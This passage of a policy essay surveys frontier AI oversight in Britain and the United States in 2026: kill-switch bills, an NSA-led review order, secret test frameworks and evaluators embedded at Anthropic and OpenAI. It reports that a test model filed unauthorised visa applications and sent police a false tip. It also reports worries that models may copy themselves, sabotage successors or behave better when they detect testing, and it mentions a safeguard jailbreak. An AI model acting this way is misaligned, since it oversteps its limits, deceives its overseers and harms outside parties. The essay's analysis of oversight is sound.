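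Ministers then delayed the bill. According to The Guardian, they wanted to stay in line with the Trump administration and worried that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. By June 2025 they were planning a wider bill that would also cover copyright, already a subject of bitter dispute between AI companies and the creative industries. This tied a fairly narrow safety measure to a much harder political problem.

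The government did not introduce the wider AI bill either. In a Commons debate in December 2025, an MP called it "profoundly disappointing" that there would be no AI bill in that session and asked for a stronger statutory remit for AISI (Parallel Parliament, *AI Safety Debate*, 2025). By April 2026 ministers were defending a different approach, regulating AI at the point of use. Narayan repeated the government's preference for this approach when asked about compulsory independent assessments before developers build systems with dangerous offensive capabilities (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

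The OpenAI incident renewed the debate over legislation but did not change the government's position. On 8 September 2026 Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs the human rights committee, was due to present a bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI. ControlAI has drafted a law of this kind, the *UK ASI Security Bill*, which defines capabilities such as breaking into computer systems without human help and obtaining enough money to acquire infrastructure. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government would not support Sobel's bill but left room for narrower measures against national security risks.

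Ministers also rejected an emergency power to switch off dangerous models in Britain. According to a BBC story quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), they argued that blocking a model in Britain would achieve little if people elsewhere could still use or build it. That objection is reasonable for dangers that cross borders, such as a new pathogen. It is weaker when the model runs inside a British bank or hospital, because switching it off would at least protect the people who depend on that institution.

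Twelve days later, Narayan (2026) assured Byrne, who chairs the business committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In October, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that ministers were struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

### Why the Burnham government puts international principles first

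Burnham's current plan starts with an international agreement. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four principles for the agreement, which it calls the Manchester Compact. They include the openness and independent checks that Burnham wants from developers. They also require that humans can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, and that AI serves the public good and is kept from people who would misuse it.

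Burnham's argument for this order is partly about timing. He told MPs that the decisive choices would come during Britain's presidency, and that common principles would get governments "talking the same language". As evidence that the danger was growing, he said the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

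Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC on 6 December that a British AI law might cause the country to lose access to frontier models, and that no single country could pass one alone (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). Reynolds also thinks compulsory independent testing before release would be counter-productive. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) adds that the argument rests on the concentration of frontier development in the United States and China. Constantin, citing The Guardian, reports that officials fear a new regulator could cause AISI to lose its early access to American models.

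Byrne answered that Parliament can still set the terms for AI that companies sell in Britain, though how far a national law can reach foreign developers is a large question. Even if one accepts the fear behind Reynolds's argument, it is weak because it treats a duty to report incidents as if it carried the same risk as a power to ban a model. A developer that would leave the British market to avoid a ban might well stay and file a report. The officials' fear is also a reason to doubt the voluntary approach. If AISI keeps its access only while Parliament does not legislate, then developers, or the American government, can in effect veto British law.

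The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require providers of essential services, such as water and energy, to report serious attacks within 24 hours, with fines for those that do not comply. If someone used a frontier model to mount a serious attack on a water company, the company would have to report it, but the committee found no comparable duty on the model's developer.

An international agreement could remove the incentive for companies to move to the country with the weakest rules, but it could also take years and produce only general promises. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, sees the G20 presidency as a real opportunity for Britain but thinks the plan needs both the United States and China. Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, has called for testing before release to become the norm, and a G20 statement might help establish it. But AISI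 would still need a developer's permission for each test unless some country turned the norm into law. Britain could create a limited duty to report incidents and provide access without waiting for the compact, and this would give Burnham a working example to show other governments.

### The American bills

The American centre was also created by a government decision, without an act of Congress. The Commerce Department announced it in November 2023 at President Biden's direction. In August 2024 the centre signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Like AISI's agreements, these were memoranda of understanding. They promised access to major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.

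An administration can easily change a body created by executive decision. President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI in January 2025, and the centre kept operating under a new name, with more emphasis on American competitiveness. Representative Obernolte's bill would give the centre a basis in law, so a later president could not simply abolish it. The bill only authorises funding, so Congress would still have to provide the money in its annual spending laws. A legal basis would protect the centre from the White House, but it would not oblige developers to cooperate with it.

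The AI Kill Switch bill, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, goes much further. The Homeland Security secretary would decide when to shut down or slow a model, after consulting the director of national intelligence and the commerce secretary, according to *House AI kill switch bill unveiled*, from Lieu's office. The testing centre belongs to the Commerce Department, so its findings could inform the decision through the commerce secretary. As in the British committee's plan, testers would advise and another official would give the order.

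The bill described in *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill* (Office of Rep. Lieu) would generally cover systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. These companies would have to maintain the technical means to stop a model's operations, cut off users and shut the system down completely. Violations could cost up to $2 million a day, and ignoring a shutdown order up to $20 million a day.

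The larger penalty would far exceed the daily revenue of a company at the bottom of the range, which takes in about $1.4 million a day from its models. A company earning $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day, could ignore the order, pay the full penalty and keep 85 per cent of its daily revenue. A penalty based on a share of revenue, as in the EU's AI Act, would rise as the company's revenue grew. The revenue test could also leave out a developer that builds a very capable model and keeps it for internal use.

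### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposes that the government step in earlier. The plan calls for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators who work inside the companies. The government could block risky training, and a developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Amodei opposes a general pause.

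The waiting period is the most unusual part of the plan. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would learn of an incident after it had happened, and under the Kill Switch bill it could end one. Amodei wants time to test a new model before its developer uses it to work on the next one, the stage that worries AISI's directors. The waiting period would be harder to enforce than a rule about public release. Customers notice a product launch, but the government would need people or records inside the company to learn that a model had begun writing its successor's code.

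David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture occurs when a public body comes to serve the industry it oversees. The suspicion here is that a leading company wants rules that its smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Anthropic has lawyers, safety researchers and long experience with government testers, so a compulsory assessment would cost it proportionately less than it would cost a new competitor. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had backed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September, which may have looked to Sacks like established companies protecting their position.

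Sacks had made the same accusation in October 2025, over Anthropic's support for regulation in California. Amodei replied that month in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025) that the California law exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that Anthropic had supported the exemption to protect start-ups. He added that many start-ups are Anthropic's customers, so the company would gain nothing by harming them.

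This reply works for small companies. It is weaker for a rival that is large enough to be covered but has years less experience dealing with regulators. Sacks's charge, however, concerns the motives of only one supporter. The British committees, ControlAI and the sponsors of the Kill Switch bill also support the idea but do not sell frontier models, and some of them would impose stricter rules than Amodei proposes.

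The details of a law would matter more than who first suggested it. A duty to hand over a model to government testers requires little from a developer beyond staff time, whereas a licence with a long application favours companies that can pay for a compliance department. If the cost of training a competitive model keeps rising, the test's fixed threshold of $100 million in computing will exclude fewer young companies each year. Congress would have to revise the figure, and the largest developers would have a strong incentive to lobby over it.

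## The case for testing led by the White House and security agencies

While Congress considered these bills, the Trump administration set up its own system for reviewing frontier models, without asking Congress for new powers. Security agencies lead it, chiefly the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks.

The policy changed after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. In May, Axios's *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the White House's cyber office was working on a plan for the Pentagon to safety-test models before federal, state and local governments used them. People at the leading AI companies told Axios they were cooperating with the White House, and by Axios's account the companies saw this as a way to avoid harsher measures.

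### Why security agencies might be the right testers

To judge how dangerous a model's hacking skill is, a tester needs to know what foreign hackers can already do and which weaknesses in important systems remain unrepaired. Governments keep much of this secret. A civilian researcher might find that a model can break into a certain kind of industrial controller, but an intelligence officer might also know that a hostile state has tried to do the same for years and always failed at one step. Weapons raise a similar problem, since only people who know how to make a nerve agent can tell whether a chatbot's advice would work.

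There are also good reasons to keep some results secret. A report that describes how testers defeated a safeguard helps the people the safeguard is meant to stop. If the government published its threshold for a dangerous model, a developer could train a model to score just below it.

The strongest argument is probably about timing. A model that finds unknown flaws in software helps both attackers and defenders, so it matters who gets it first. If the government and the operators of power grids and hospitals get the model a few weeks before anyone else, they can find and patch some of the flaws in their own software. Because open-weight models catch up so quickly, even a month's head start is valuable.

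Security agencies can also act on what they find, whereas AISI can only pass its findings on. For example, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks, can issue directives that other federal agencies must follow.

These are strong reasons for security agencies to take part in testing, but weaker reasons for them to run it. AISI is a civilian body, yet it can use national security information and withholds its most sensitive results from the public. The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it breaks into foreign systems and may want to keep a newly discovered flaw for its own use even when patching it would make everyone else safer.

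### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gives the government up to 30 days with a new model. A draft from May would have allowed up to 90 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Some people in the industry wanted 14 days. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that Politico called the change from the draft a victory for the AI industry.

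The full text, which appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave three departments 60 days to set up the review. They were the Treasury, the Department of War (formerly Defense), acting through the NSA, and Homeland Security, acting through CISA. They had to consult several White House officials and the Commerce Department, acting through NIST. The order does not mention NIST's own AI testing centre. The review has four steps:

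1. The departments create a classified test of "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets that description. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners".
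4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get early access to the model so that they can help protect critical infrastructure.

The order's 30-day window ends at the release to trusted partners, although many accounts say it ends at public release. The public could wait longer, because the order sets no limit on the time between the two releases.

The threshold concerns only hacking. A model that was mediocre at hacking but gave excellent help with a pathogen would not be a covered frontier model, although biological weapons are part of the usual argument for putting security agencies in charge. The order fits the argument about a head start much better. It directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate, and creates a Treasury-led clearinghouse to find and confirm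 software flaws and coordinate patches.

The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) likewise presents the order as part of a policy of removing burdens on AI companies. But the order's clause only limits what officials can do under that section. The final section preserves every power agencies have under other laws. It also says the order gives nobody a right they can enforce in court, so a developer could not sue under the order if officials kept its model for 40 days.

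### The June directive to Anthropic

Ten days later, on 12 June, the government used one of those other powers. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security told Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to an analysis in Lawfare, the bureau cited a possible jailbreak of the models' safeguards against hacking. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours. The United States had previously applied export controls to the chips that train AI models, but never to a model.

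The government did not publish the legal basis. Alan Rozenshtein, also writing in Lawfare, thinks Commerce most likely relied on the Export Administration Regulations. These cover technology as well as physical goods, and treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Rozenshtein finds this at least legally plausible. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises his main objection as the lack of a coherent legal framework to determine when the government should use such a power or what standard it should apply.

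The episode supports both sides. If testers find a hole in the safeguards of a model that is very good at hacking, somebody should be able to act that night, and no British official could have done so. But the directive was crude. It also cut off Americans, including any who were using the models to find flaws in their own systems. The next day the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model and advertised that access to it had no borders. An article in War on the Rocks argues that each unpredictable pause in access to American models pushes developers, businesses and governments towards Chinese ones.

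Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations think tank, called the directive a de facto ban in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*. Commerce later withdrew the directive, but other developers still did not know what might prompt another.

### How officials came to choose early users

Two weeks after the directive, OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 to everyone. The administration asked it to stagger the release, starting with a smaller group, according to *License to model* (2026) by the law firm HSF Kramer. OpenAI agreed. On 26 June it opened a limited preview for a few trusted partners and told the government who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company was working with the government towards a general release as fast as it could. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green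 light" for a broad launch.

The delay lasted 12 days, well within the 30 that the order allows. But the departments had not finished designing the voluntary framework, so OpenAI complied with a request that had no agreed procedure. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, reports that government officials approved the early users of GPT-5.6 one by one.

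In July CNBC reported that this control was becoming a general practice. Anthropic had chosen which organisations could use Mythos through its Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had a similar programme, Daybreak. A new government programme, Gold Eagle, would now have to approve the partners. Later accounts of the CNBC story differ on how far this had gone. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, writes that the government was already dictating who got access, while Quartz (2026) describes an administration that was "moving to take control". Both rely on CNBC's unnamed sources, so they do not confirm each other.

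There is a reasonable case for having the government approve which partners get early access to a model. A company might favor its largest customers over a rural water utility that needs the model more, and it may not know that a foreign intelligence service has infiltrated one of the firms it chose. But early access is commercially valuable, and officials who grant it in private can use it to reward their friends.

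### The August framework

CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that a White House official confirmed on 3 August that the voluntary framework was final but gave no details. The next day the administration presented it to more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that those at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. The framework may not have been quite finished, since 高 writes that participants were still discussing whether they needed to meet again to settle the details.

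The administration told the companies that it would not publish the framework, a decision Forlini (2026) reported on the day of the meeting in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. CBS News reported in September that the document was still unreleased (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), as did Lawfare on 13 October. No release had come to light by November.

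The public therefore knows the framework mainly from the order and from people who attended the meeting:

- It tests whether frontier models can carry out cyberattacks, and taking part is voluntary, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*.
- Before the meeting, Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that it would probably resemble the evaluations already under way.
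- Presidential advisers told the companies that it would not cover open-weight models for the time being, as two people with knowledge of the meeting confirmed to reporters.
- No single department or official was in charge. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, led the work together with the Treasury and commerce secretaries.

The exemption for open-weight models is hard to reconcile with the purpose of the tests, because nobody can recall such a model once it is released. The exemption may exist because some of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, and their developers would be unlikely to submit them to the NSA. That does not explain why American developers of open-weight models should be exempt.

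Secrecy also weakens a voluntary scheme because a company that did not attend the meeting has to decide whether to submit a model without knowing how long officials may keep it or who will see it. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that people in the industry expected some companies to stay out for this reason.

In September, more than two dozen groups from the left and right asked Trump to publish the framework, arguing that the government had a "fundamental responsibility" to disclose how it reviews models (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). Their letter, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026), welcomes the administration's efforts to make AI both innovative and safe but objects to the confidential process. *A secret AI review framework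 is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) adds that the secrecy favours the biggest companies because most open-source developers did not get to see the framework.

The security argument justifies only part of this secrecy. Publishing the test questions or the threshold could help attackers or let developers game the test. An attacker would probably gain much less from knowing the deadlines, the kinds of organisation that can become trusted partners, or how a company can contest a decision.

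### The Super Intelligence Force and the demand for incident reports

The administration's next step was another voluntary agreement. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that on 29 September Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord that included independent audits and measures to stop models from entering systems they should not. Trump called it "morally binding". He also set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to work out how the government should handle the technology. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor of the government's personnel office and Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the Pentagon.

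On 9 October the task force announced that AI companies must report incidents involving their models immediately and repair the harm. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," its leaders wrote in a statement published in full in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). Anthropic had just told the government about several incidents. One of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, and an official there said nobody had hacked its systems. Police in Philadelphia said an Anthropic model had also sent them a false tip about a murder.

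Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September and contacted the State Department on 8 October, more than a week later. The FRONTIER Act would allow 72 hours. The task force had a good reason to want faster reports, but its demand was legally just a statement by four officials. Curi and colleagues point out that the task force did not explain how it would enforce the demand or what penalties a company might face. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called the demand a rare attempt by this administration to exert more power over AI companies.

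The visa applications also show a gap in the order. Filling in a public web form takes no hacking skill, so a model well below the NSA's threshold could do it. The problem was that the model acted in the real world when it should not have, and a review built around cyberattacks would miss that.

The task force seems to have recognised that its subject is wider than hacking. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, it commissioned a report from the president's science advisers. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists the report's three areas as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and technology with both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability". The meeting also started a 120-day period for settling the government's approach, which runs until about 12 February 2027. Michael is to build a reporting system that gives the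 government early warning of breaches and jailbreaks. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports, citing Bloomberg, that the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

A licensing system requires companies to get permission before they act and penalizes those that act without it. The American order requires no permission and contains no penalties. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published in August by the left-leaning Center for American Progress, Adam Conner, who works on technology policy there, argues that the administration has nevertheless created both in practice. OpenAI, which had just seen the government force a competitor's best models off the market, waited for officials to agree before it released GPT-5.6. Conner accepts that no single step creates a licensing system,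 but thinks the steps together do.

*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls the order voluntary in form but highlights the classified tests and the review window that the government manages. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Yicai that the result is a "soft compliance system", because a company has no room to refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security.

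The administration answers that it does not approve AI releases and that companies take part voluntarily, Constantin reports. The text of the order supports this. OpenAI also described its limited preview as a response to a request, and no known law would have stopped it from refusing. But Altman said OpenAI was working with the government to reach general release, which a company that believed it was free to launch would not need to do.

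The evidence that companies need permission is stronger than the evidence that the government punishes them for going without it. Commerce justified the June directive by citing a suspected jailbreak, not a refusal to submit a model for review. Conner concedes that the directive may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but he distrusts it because the Pentagon had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February. His claim that the directive starkly contradicts the order's promise not to require licences goes too far, because the promise covers only one section of the order and Commerce seems to have acted under a different law. It is more worrying that the promise never protected developers from the power the government used.

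Conner gives hypothetical examples of abuse. Officials could make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. A president could hold back one company's model while a competitor in which his family had invested went ahead. The present arrangement can delay a company much as a published licensing law would, but without the known criteria, deadline and right to appeal to a court that such a law would provide.

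In October, Conner returned to the subject in Lawfare with *The Many Open Questions* (2026), which asked which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters a great deal to AISI, which lost early access in September. Senators had already asked, in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026), for the public process and standards for deciding when a model is dangerous enough for the government to restrict. The letter gave the administration 30 days to reply and allowed it to put secrets in a classified annex, which would have protected them without hiding the rules.

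Most of these critics do not object to the government having the power to restrict models. Conner wants Congress to consider giving the president that power temporarily, with compulsory disclosure, court review and perhaps a right for Congress to overrule the decision. The article in War on the Rocks goes further and calls for the kind of formal body that the order was written to avoid.

### The Federation of American Scientists' proposals

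Some of these faults could also be corrected while leaving the security agencies in charge. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. If the NSA's test contains an error, nobody outside the agency has the knowledge or access to notice.

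The federation, a think tank on science policy, proposes that the Pentagon bring in federally funded research centres to assess the model, while federal agencies make the final decision. These centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, already do secret work for the government. They have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers. The government already uses a similar procedure to approve cloud services for its own use.

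This would provide a second opinion without revealing the test to the public. It would take time, but the federation considers the delay manageable. But the centres would be more independent of developers than of the government. Several depend on contracts from the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, so they may hesitate to tell the NSA that its standard is wrong.

The federation's other proposal is easier to carry out. NIST would consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria for trusted partners that depend on what an organisation does. A small water company could see whether it qualifies for early access, and officials would find it harder to justify giving a new model to a political party.

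## The case for testers outside government

The research centres that the Federation of American Scientists would bring in still depend on government contracts. Other reformers would leave most testing to organisations owned by neither the state nor a developer, such as nonprofits, audit firms or a standards body run by the industry. They argue that governments change priorities too easily, as happened at the American testing centre when the administration changed. A nonprofit can keep its methods and staff through an election. It is also free of civil service pay caps, although one funded by donations may still struggle to match AI companies' salaries.

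Private testers have done this work for longer than governments have. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reported on GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023, before any national institute existed. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* dates the company's support for outside tests of early model versions to GPT-4. For GPT-5, the company arranged outside assessments of hacking, deception, laboratory planning and long autonomous tasks.

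METR's record also shows how much a private tester depends on developers. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports up to September 2026, 12 of which METR produced in partnership with the developer. The other three cover the open-weight Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen. A private tester can avoid the politics of a national institute, but it still needs the developer's permission to access a closed model before release.

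### Why evaluators want to work inside the companies

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works within a developer under an agreed scope and agreed publication rights. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, sets out the case in Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Until recently, outside testers often received only the finished version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo gives three reasons why this is not enough:

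- Some of the worst dangers may arise while the company is using the model internally. A model could run unauthorised copies of itself there, or corrupt the model that will replace it.
- Many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model, for example on whether its monitors cover every use.
- A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would.

Apollo's main example is the attack on Hugging Face, which arose long before the model was finished.

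For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR used this access to assess the risk that AI agents inside the companies would act against their developers' wishes. The four companies are competitors, and no law required them to let the same outside group examine their unreleased models.

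### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the arrangement with METR on 15 October. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the material and publish their conclusions. Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI in September, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November.

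| Arrangement | Scope | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices; six staff | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | No veto; Anthropic can redact material in agreed categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developer; six staff, four months | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | Two reports; OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential material |
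| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Independent, but OpenAI can redact confidential material |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests; six weeks | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | One report, with nothing on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
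| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Model internals | Findings as the work proceeds, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

The biggest difference is in access. METR's staff at Anthropic have company laptops and desks, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). At OpenAI, each assessor gets the access its project needs. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

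At OpenAI, METR examines a single training run. It can set its own priorities within that run and may learn a lot about how bad behaviour develops, but the fixed subject makes it hard to follow a lead into another part of the company. METR's brief at Anthropic is broader and includes the company's incidents and practices.

Anthropic and OpenAI can both redact material. Anthropic's categories for redaction include customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic itself decides whether something falls into a category. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)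 calls the right to explain such limits publicly an essential part of the agreement.

A different rule applies to what Apollo learns from OpenAI's employees. Apollo can publish this information only if the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). This guards against publishing an engineer's mistaken remark as fact. It also lets OpenAI keep a worried engineer's account out of the report if Apollo has no other evidence, although Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

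OpenAI can also request delays so that it has time to fix problems before assessors publish them, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. That is reasonable while a safeguard is unrepaired, but a long delay could postpone publication of a bad finding until after a product launch. EconoTimes mentions no such delay in its account of Anthropic's terms.

The restriction on Transluce is harder to defend. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish any results about that model. Apollo's argument for embedding rests largely on the dangers of internal use, so the restriction withholds some of the evidence that embedding is meant to produce. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which gives somebody outside management a chance to act on it, but no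 government or member of the public will see it.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of Altman's promise. Mowshowitz agrees, but is glad that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible assessors. He thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work than an independent assessment. Transluce plans a fuller assessment early in 2027, which will show whether OpenAI will offer more than these pilots.

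### What METR's work at Anthropic has produced

The terms at Anthropic have already improved. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under an earlier agreement that let the company veto publication or redact any part of the review. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. An evaluator who knows that a client can block a report may still soften it in advance, so removing the veto was an improvement even though Anthropic had not used it.

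A more critical finding followed in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR had seen a private version of the risk report and a lot of other internal data. A tester with black-box access could hardly have reached this conclusion, because it depended on how the models affected work inside the company.

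METR also reported on the pace of Anthropic's research. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, asked the company why it had redacted parts of that report. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the full version because the redacted information could help other developers move faster. White conceded that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

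METR's staff have information about Anthropic that a parliamentary committee has asked for and cannot get. The public has to trust METR's judgement. To earn that trust, METR takes no payment for risk assessments, relies on donations and publishes a policy on conflicts of interest. It does accept free access and computing credit from developers.

Neither of those measures requires anyone to act on a finding. If METR is right about the threshold, Anthropic should perhaps have taken extra precautions in July, but METR has no power to order them. Supporters of embedding answer that publicity itself puts pressure on a company, especially one that has staked its reputation on safety. That argument is weaker for a developer that has made no safety promises.

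### Whether a developer can send its assessors home

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom banking regulators place inside the largest banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it. An American bank would be breaking the law if it shut out its federal examiners, while Anthropic would be breaking only a promise if it ended METR's access.

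Gyges also thinks METR has too few people and is too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the standards that apply to accountants. Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic published its terms. The lack of a veto answers part of the criticism, but six people are still a small team for a company of Anthropic's size.

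Assessors reply that throwing them out would harm a developer, since they could say so publicly and people would draw conclusions. Amodei goes further by proposing legislation that would require evaluators inside the leading companies. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic also aims to propose, by 15 December, ways for governments to fund such evaluators and protect their access and independence. If the security of private testing depends on a law, its supporters still need the state to guarantee access, though not to do the testing.

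### Hassabis's proposal for a self-regulator

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit that regulates American brokerage firms and is funded by fees from its members. FINRA writes rules, inspects firms, and can fine, suspend or expel those that break the rules. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its decisions.

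An AI body with the same structure would fix several weaknesses of embedded assessment. Fees from developers could pay for well-qualified staff without a vote in Congress. Membership would require companies to admit inspectors, so no company could decide what they examined or end an inspection early. The body could also change its tests as models improved, without waiting for a new statute.

FINRA has this authority because federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities with the public to join. A voluntary AI version would bind only the developers that chose to join. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the Securities and Exchange Commission had reviewed the decision, so a private body that could keep a model off the market would probably need similar supervision by a public agency.

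The AI body would also have far fewer members than FINRA, which oversees more than 3,000 brokerage firms and can discipline or lose one without much harm to its budget. Each of the handful of frontier developers would pay a large share of the body's costs and compete directly with the others. They might go easy on one another, or write rules that a newcomer could not meet. Hassabis runs one of the companies the body would oversee, which makes the worry about regulatory capture hard to avoid. A board with a majority of outsiders would help, as would fees that a member could not withhold during a dispute.

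### Audits required by law

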